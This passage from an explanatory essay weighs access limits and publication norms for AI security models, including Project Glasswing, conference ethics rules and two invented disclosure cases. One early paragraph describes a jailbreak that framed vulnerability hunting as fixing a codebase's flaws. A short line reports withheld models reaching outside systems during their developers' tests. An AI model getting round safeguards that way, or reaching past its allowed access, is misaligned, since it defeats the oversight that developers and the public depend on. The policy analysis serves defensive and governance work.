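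A safeguard can fail before a competitor publishes anything. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. It could comply only by shutting both models off for everyone.

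Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, but the company expects that someone eventually will.

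If Anthropic's account is right, the bypass gave attackers very little. The bypass also shows why the safeguards are hard to design, since a maintainer repairing a program and a criminal attacking it can begin with the same request, and the model has to find the flaw either way. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for. Anthropic was offering the model again by 21 August, when it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a service that scans customers' code.

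It is harder to tell whether anyone has obtained restricted access by theft. A thief with an approved account would look like an ordinary customer until the developer noticed something odd in the logs. The risk also grows as a programme expands. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each member has a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account. The chance that at least one member does is

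1 − 0.99^n

That comes to about 39% for the 50 or so original Glasswing members, 87% for 200 members, and over 99% for the more than 650 partners in Google's programme. Theft of an account is much less serious than theft of the weights because the developer can close the account, but a thief might need only a few hours to produce an exploit.

Withheld models have also entered outside systems during their developers' own tests, a risk that vetting customers doesn't remove.

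### Small maintainers and outsiders

The first members of Glasswing were mostly large companies, while volunteers write much of the software they depend on. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) accepts that restricting such models is practical but objects that it mainly protects companies that can afford the contracts. Independent maintainers still have to deal with what the models find.

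Even if they passed the checks, most volunteers could not afford a search like the one Anthropic ran on OpenBSD, which cost almost $20,000. GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens.

The companies have responded with money and free services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August, and individual researchers can now apply for the company's Defense Access tier. This is a partial answer, because a free scan helps a maintainer who has time to act on the results, but money for another programmer would probably do more for one who is already overwhelmed.

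Anthropic has also given access to far fewer users than it expects to need it. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then it had admitted about 200 organisations, or one in a thousand if the true need is 200,000.

### Security as a business

Restricting a model can also be good marketing. OpenAI released four security models in 2026, and its new chief revenue officer came from the cybersecurity software industry. The research firm Gartner expects companies to spend $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity in 2026, nearly double the 2025 total. OpenAI also lets firms such as IBM, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks build its models into their security products, which could disadvantage competitors without that access.

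Willison conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement about it, but he thought Anthropic's caution was justified, partly because experienced maintainers had independently noticed a sudden improvement in AI-written bug reports. A company also has a commercial reason to release its best model, since withholding it means giving up sales to everyone outside the programme. A restriction can be profitable and still protect people, so its effects are better evidence of whether it helps than the company's motives are.

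### Who should decide?

Anthropic's choice of Glasswing partners determined which hospitals, banks and governments could search for their weaknesses first. As Tech Jack Solutions argues, "the access architecture itself is the policy decision." An organisation outside the group couldn't get Mythos Preview, however good its security or however much it offered to pay. Even the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly had to wait until June.

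Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, could eventually run such projects. It also says governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair legal process. The research institute IAPS goes further in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, urging policymakers to treat these capabilities as a national security risk that needs urgent action.

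The June shutdown shows that government control can also go badly. Anthropic says that the order gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Government control of access would be easier to defend if officials had to publish their criteria, explain their decisions and hear appeals. The same requirements could apply to the companies, which currently decide most applications themselves.

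### Was the danger exaggerated?

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck argues that Anthropic overstated the threat, because attackers have exploited very few of the flaws credited to the company. Daniel Stenberg's experience with curl also counts against the more dramatic claims. In the spring he spent hours a day on AI-assisted reports and called many of them "really good", but by November he had rejected most of the Mythos reports he had reviewed.

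There is also strong evidence on the other side. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel said that AI reports had gone from obvious rubbish to real findings within about a month. OpenAI's later search produced 948 working Linux exploits, and 588 of the underlying flaws were previously unknown. According to CyberScoop, the security organisations Cloud Security Alliance, SANS and OWASP concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI.

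The number of early attacks had not risen by the middle of 2026. Garrity attributes this to the danger being smaller than Anthropic said, but we would expect the same result if the restrictions had worked. We can test the two explanations once criminals can download an equally capable model. If attacks on unpatched systems then rise sharply, the danger was real and the delay was useful; otherwise, Garrity's explanation will be the stronger one.

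## How should a researcher or laboratory decide what to release?

Researchers have to decide what to publish before anyone knows how much harm it will do. Under the most practical proposals, they judge each part of a project separately, so they can still publish a harmless paper when another component is dangerous.

### What, when and to whom

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, divide the decision into three questions.

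| Question | Options |
|---|---|
| What to release | A system anyone can run, a system others can modify, source code, training data, trained models, a paper, ideas for harmful uses |
| When | At once, on a fixed date, after a particular event, in stages, or after a review that the researchers repeat every few months |
| To whom | Everyone, people whom the researchers approve one by one, people or organisations cleared for a given level of risk, or research groups that trust one another |

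It is safer for a laboratory to name both a date and an event that will end a publication limit. A fixed date gives defenders time to prepare and commits the researchers to openness. An event, such as another group publishing the same technique, can end the limit once secrecy has become pointless. But the event may never happen, and a laboratory that promises only to review its decision every two months can renew the limit forever.

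Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "access ratchet" to mean that people generally can't undo wider access to a technology, so researchers can correct a release that was too small but not one that was too large. They also admit that limits can fail, because two papers that each look harmless may be dangerous together, and researchers who ignore an agreement to hold back can gain an advantage over those who keep it.

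Researchers who release work on request must check who is asking, and they often do so with a few web searches. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest funding a shared vetting system instead.

### The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit organisation whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommends that:

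1. researchers state in every paper what is new, what it is for, what harm could follow and how much computing it took;
2. they discuss possible harms with colleagues throughout a project;
3. research leaders review those harms early, while the project is still easy to change;
4. leaders commend people who point out risks;
5. conferences and journals have reviewers judge how thoroughly the authors considered possible harms;
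6. a separate panel, with experts from several fields, judges whether a paper is too risky to publish in full.

The computing figure helps readers estimate who could afford to repeat the work. The separate panel protects authors who are honest about dangers, because if reviewers rejected papers for the dangers they listed, authors would soon list fewer. The panel can suggest removing a passage or giving the code only to vetted people before it considers rejecting the paper.

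Partnership on AI also lists ways its advice could backfire. It wants researchers with bigger advances to discuss harm at greater length, which could tempt them to play down their results. Criminals could use a published list of possible abuses as a guide, though a journal could collect the list for review and print only part of it.

The field has no agreed definition of risky research. Partnership on AI suggests risk levels like those for biological laboratories. It describes the ability to impersonate humans and the ability to make an activity vastly more scalable as signs of higher risk. Face animation would meet the first description, and automated vulnerability finding would meet the second.

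### From codes of conduct to law

Hagendorff considers a wider range of measures, including some that governments would have to impose. He pairs each one with a possible side effect.

| Type | Measure | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Legal regulation | Less innovation and scientific freedom |
| | Compulsory registration or reporting | Some research goes secret |
| | Export controls | Black markets |
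| Voluntary rules | Security guidelines | Nobody puts them into practice |
| | Self-governance by organisations | Some important organisations don't take part |
| | International standards | Too abstract for particular cases |
| | Risk assessment before publication | Scientists play down risks to get published |
| Informal | Codes of conduct | A fig leaf against criticism |
| | Sharing information with partners | A partner abuses the trust |
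| | Teaching people about risks | Malicious people learn too |
| | Channels for whistleblowers | Whistleblowers suffer reprisals |
| | Transparency | Inspiration for abuse |
| Technical | Central access to a model under licence | A few organisations gain power |

The last side effect is already visible in programmes such as Project Glasswing.

Voluntary rules also depend on researchers accepting that somebody may limit their work. Hagendorff cites interviews in which mathematicians described what they would do with a dangerous algorithm, such as a fast way of factoring large numbers that would break common encryption. They typically said they would post it online immediately, which no journal editor could prevent.

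### What conferences require

USENIX Security is one of the four leading academic security conferences. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) required every paper to include an ethics appendix covering whom the work could affect, what harm it might do and why the authors decided to publish. USENIX expected researchers to report vulnerabilities as soon as they found them. A team that hadn't done so before submitting risked rejection unless it showed convincingly that waiting was better for users. USENIX adds that not publishing finished research is sometimes the most ethical choice.

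The conference also wants authors to share their code and data. They may withhold material to keep attackers from using a method before defences are in place, but they have to explain why. According to the *Submission instructions* for code and data, if the reviewers find the explanation insufficient, the authors must share the material or the paper will not be published.

For the 2027 conference, USENIX strongly encourages the ethics appendix but no longer requires it. Reviewers still assess ethics and can reject a paper on ethical grounds. Authors who can't publish their code should let the reviewers see it in confidence if possible. They can also ask USENIX to withhold an accepted paper until the conference opens on 11 August 2027. This can delay first-round papers, whose final versions are due on 14 January, by almost seven months.

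Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, advise authors on reducing harm. NeurIPS (2026) says it rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. In past cases, it gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. NeurIPS also asks researchers in its code of ethics to put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, such as making users agree to a code of conduct (NeurIPS), though such an agreement probably wouldn't stop a forger.

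We don't know how often conferences change or refuse papers because the content is dangerous. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues) reports that USENIX Security rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round for 2025, but mainly because they lacked the newly required ethics section.

Hantke and colleagues also interviewed 20 security researchers, some of whom had chaired these conferences. Their study reports that at three of the four leading venues, a reviewer flags a paper, one or two ethics committee members question the authors, and the committee makes a recommendation to the chairs, who decide. Many interviewees said that writing an ethics section had made them think. But one chair said that almost everyone hated compulsory ethics sections, and two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or using a language model to write theirs.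 Partnership on AI had warned in 2021 that badly designed rules could become a box-ticking exercise and cause resentment.

### What laboratories do

Companies can publish without a conference, so their internal rules matter more. In a 2019 statement that Ovadya and Whittlestone quote, Google said it reviews research for possible abuse before sharing it. It said it considers the likely benefit and harm, how unusual the work is, and what could reduce the risk.

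Companies also delay papers for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying publication of "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to help competitors or to publish results that made its models look bad. Outsiders can't distinguish such an embargo from one meant to prevent misuse, and both Partnership on AI and Brundage and colleagues worry that companies will take advantage of this. A company could address this concern by stating what it is withholding, which misuse it fears and when the limit will end.

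### An invented case: a face animated from one photograph

Suppose a university group has a better method for animating a face from a single photograph during a live video call. In this example, existing open models distort the face when the head turns sideways, so some banks ask callers to turn their heads to detect fakes. A face animated with the new method would pass that check. The method could also help film studios with dubbing and let people with facial paralysis show expressions on a call.

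The group should first consider what its method adds to existing tools. The method helps fraudsters much more than people making sexual deepfakes, who can already choose from several open models, because it defeats a check that banks rely on. The limits should therefore focus on live fraud.

Researchers usually have no vendor to warn about realistic fake video, but here the group can warn the companies that sell identity checks to banks. It does so on 4 January 2027 and gives them 90 days.

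The group should also consider what criminals could rebuild. Say that training took eight rented processors ten days at $3 an hour each:

8 × 240 hours × $3 = $5,760

If the group published its training code and videos, a fraudster could afford to train a copy of the model, and withholding the weights would achieve very little. The training code therefore has to stay private for as long as the weights do.

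| Part | What the group does | What lifts the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Describes the method and its quality in full, but gives no instructions for passing a particular company's check | The 90 days end on 4 April 2027, and the paper comes out the next day |
| Code | Publishes the program that measures quality, and withholds the training code and the live version | The same conditions as for the weights |
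| Weights | Lets vetted detector researchers use them, and offers the public a demo limited to ten actors who have agreed | A downloadable model passes the same head-turn test, or the identity-check companies confirm that they have replaced the check |
| Data | Gives detector researchers 5,000 finished fakes of those actors, and keeps the training videos private | The people in the training videos agree to their release |
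| Findings | Tells the companies which checks failed | 5 April 2027, together with the paper |

If neither event has led to the weights' release by 5 April 2028, an outside panel decides again whether to release them and publishes its reasons. The group shouldn't release them automatically on that date, because the banks might still be relying on the old check.

The paper will help some skilled criminals, who could rebuild the method from it. But other groups are probably working on the same problem, and detector researchers and banks need to know what such methods can do. Most fraudsters would need a finished program, which the group is withholding.

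### An invented case: 200 flaws in open-source software

Suppose a small team's agent has found 200 flaws in 60 open-source projects. Each flaw comes with an input that crashes the program, and 30 of the flaws look severe. The agent uses a rented language model and a small model that the team trained to choose which files to search first.

The team might want to finish its paper before telling anyone. At the 20% yearly chance of rediscovery used earlier, a six-month wait would let other people find about

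200 × (1 − 0.8^0.5) ≈ 21 flaws

At 60%, the number is about 74. The team should therefore start reporting immediately.

But 200 reports at once could overwhelm the maintainers, many of whom already have a backlog. The team reports the 30 severe flaws by 15 January 2027, each with a proposed patch. It asks each project how quickly it can handle the rest, so some maintainers will hear about minor flaws weeks after the team found them. The USENIX guidelines for 2026 allow a different timetable if it serves users better, and the team would explain its choice in its ethics appendix.

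The conference calendar helps by delaying publication. USENIX publishes papers submitted by the 2027 conference's second-round deadline, 26 January, on 11 August. That is 208 days after the team's last severe report, more than twice the usual 90 days.

| Part | What the team does | What lifts the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Reports each flaw privately and publishes only a cryptographic hash of the report | After 90 days the team publishes a warning and advice for users. It adds the crashing input 45 days after a patch |
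| Paper | Explains the method and gives totals, using only patched flaws as examples | 11 August 2027 |
| Code | Shows it to reviewers in confidence and lets the 60 projects run it | 11 November 2027, or earlier if a comparable free tool appears |
| Weights | Withholds the small model that ranks files | The same date as the code |
| Data | Publishes the old flaws and patches used in training, and withholds records of the agent's searches | The records for each flaw come out with its crashing input |

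If a project has no active maintainer, the team asks a coordination centre such as CERT to look for someone who can write a patch. If nobody can, the team warns users to replace the software and reviews every six months whether releasing the crashing input would do any good. The team does not need to write full exploits, because a crash is enough evidence for most maintainers.

Announcing the names of the 60 projects at the start could put small projects at risk. Anyone with a bug-finding agent would know where to look, and a project with one volunteer may not be able to fix its flaws in time. Google's Project Zero has done something similar since July 2025, naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, but it mostly deals with large companies that can respond quickly.

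The bug finder's code comes out sooner than the face group's weights because maintainers need it to fix their own software. Under the earlier formula for net harm, a bug finder is worth publishing if the fixes reach enough users. The three-month delay gives large open-source foundations time to run the code first. A longer delay would leave out volunteers who never hear about the private offer.

### What limits cost

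Publication limits make research harder to check. Hagendorff acknowledges that other scientists can't easily confirm or refute a result without all the material behind it. Confidential access for reviewers helps, and so does the face group's decision to publish its measuring program. But a few reviewers working to a deadline won't find every mistake that hundreds of users would.

Secrecy can also hide a company's failures. Fear of misuse can justify withholding a working exploit, but rarely the fact that a product is unsafe. A laboratory could adopt a rule against withholding evidence of harm from its own systems on safety grounds, except for details an attacker would need. Outsiders would still struggle to tell whether it followed the rule.

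Limiting release also slows defensive research, because people who build detectors need recent fakes and maintainers need good bug finders. Vetted access solves this problem for someone at a well-known university or company. It works less well for a talented student in a country where the vetting staff know nobody. Checking each applicant also takes time that a small research group may not have.

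Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that limits could give a few wealthy research groups and nations too much control over AI. They think well-established processes for publication decisions could reduce this danger by making it harder for laboratories to use the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy. But while a fair process might let more people into a restricted programme, the company would still own the model and could change the terms of access. Review can also favour large firms, since small organisations may be unable to afford it. These are good reasons to keep limits short and to reserve them for work that attackers can't easily get elsewhere.

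Finally, authors are poor judges of the risks of their own work. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that many papers treat ethics inadequately because the researchers don't realise what their work could lead to. Researchers also need publications to get jobs, so they have a reason to call their work safe. Partnership on AI suggests reducing that pressure by letting researchers use a hash to prove they had a result first. They could also show employers a log of accepted but delayed papers. These measures protect the credit for a discovery, though a delayed paper still can't attract citations.

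### Who should decide?

Researchers know their own work best, so they should make the first assessment, but someone without a stake in publication should check it. University ethics boards are limited as a check because they mainly protect people who take part in experiments. USENIX doesn't expect these boards to understand security research well, so it tells authors that approval from one isn't enough.

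Conference committees have the expertise, but they see the work only once it is finished. Authors may already have posted it online, and they can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. One researcher interviewed by Hantke and colleagues had seen a leading conference accept a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds. Two senior interviewees recalled a service that advised authors on ethics before they submitted, but it closed because few people used it. The researchers who most need such advice will probably not ask for it, since they may not realise they have a problem.

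A national body could advise on the hardest cases. The United States has one for biology, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In a dispute over bird flu research, it recommended removing parts of the work, then reversed its decision after seeing a revised manuscript. Partnership on AI suggests exploring a similar board for AI but notes that the reversal leaves it unclear whether anyone would have followed the original advice. Hagendorff proposes a state agency for AI that would monitor new technology and could keep some information classified. Such an agency would need outside oversight, because intelligence services might prefer to keep a vulnerability secret for their own use.

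The two invented cases call for different arrangements. The software team can settle most questions with each maintainer, and a coordination centre can step in when they disagree. The face group has no equivalent partner, since the banks can advise on fraud but can't represent the people whose photographs a stranger might animate. Its university could set up a small panel including a detector researcher, a fraud investigator and someone who works with victims of deepfakes. The panel should be able to delay a release for a fixed period, but should have to publish its reasons each time.
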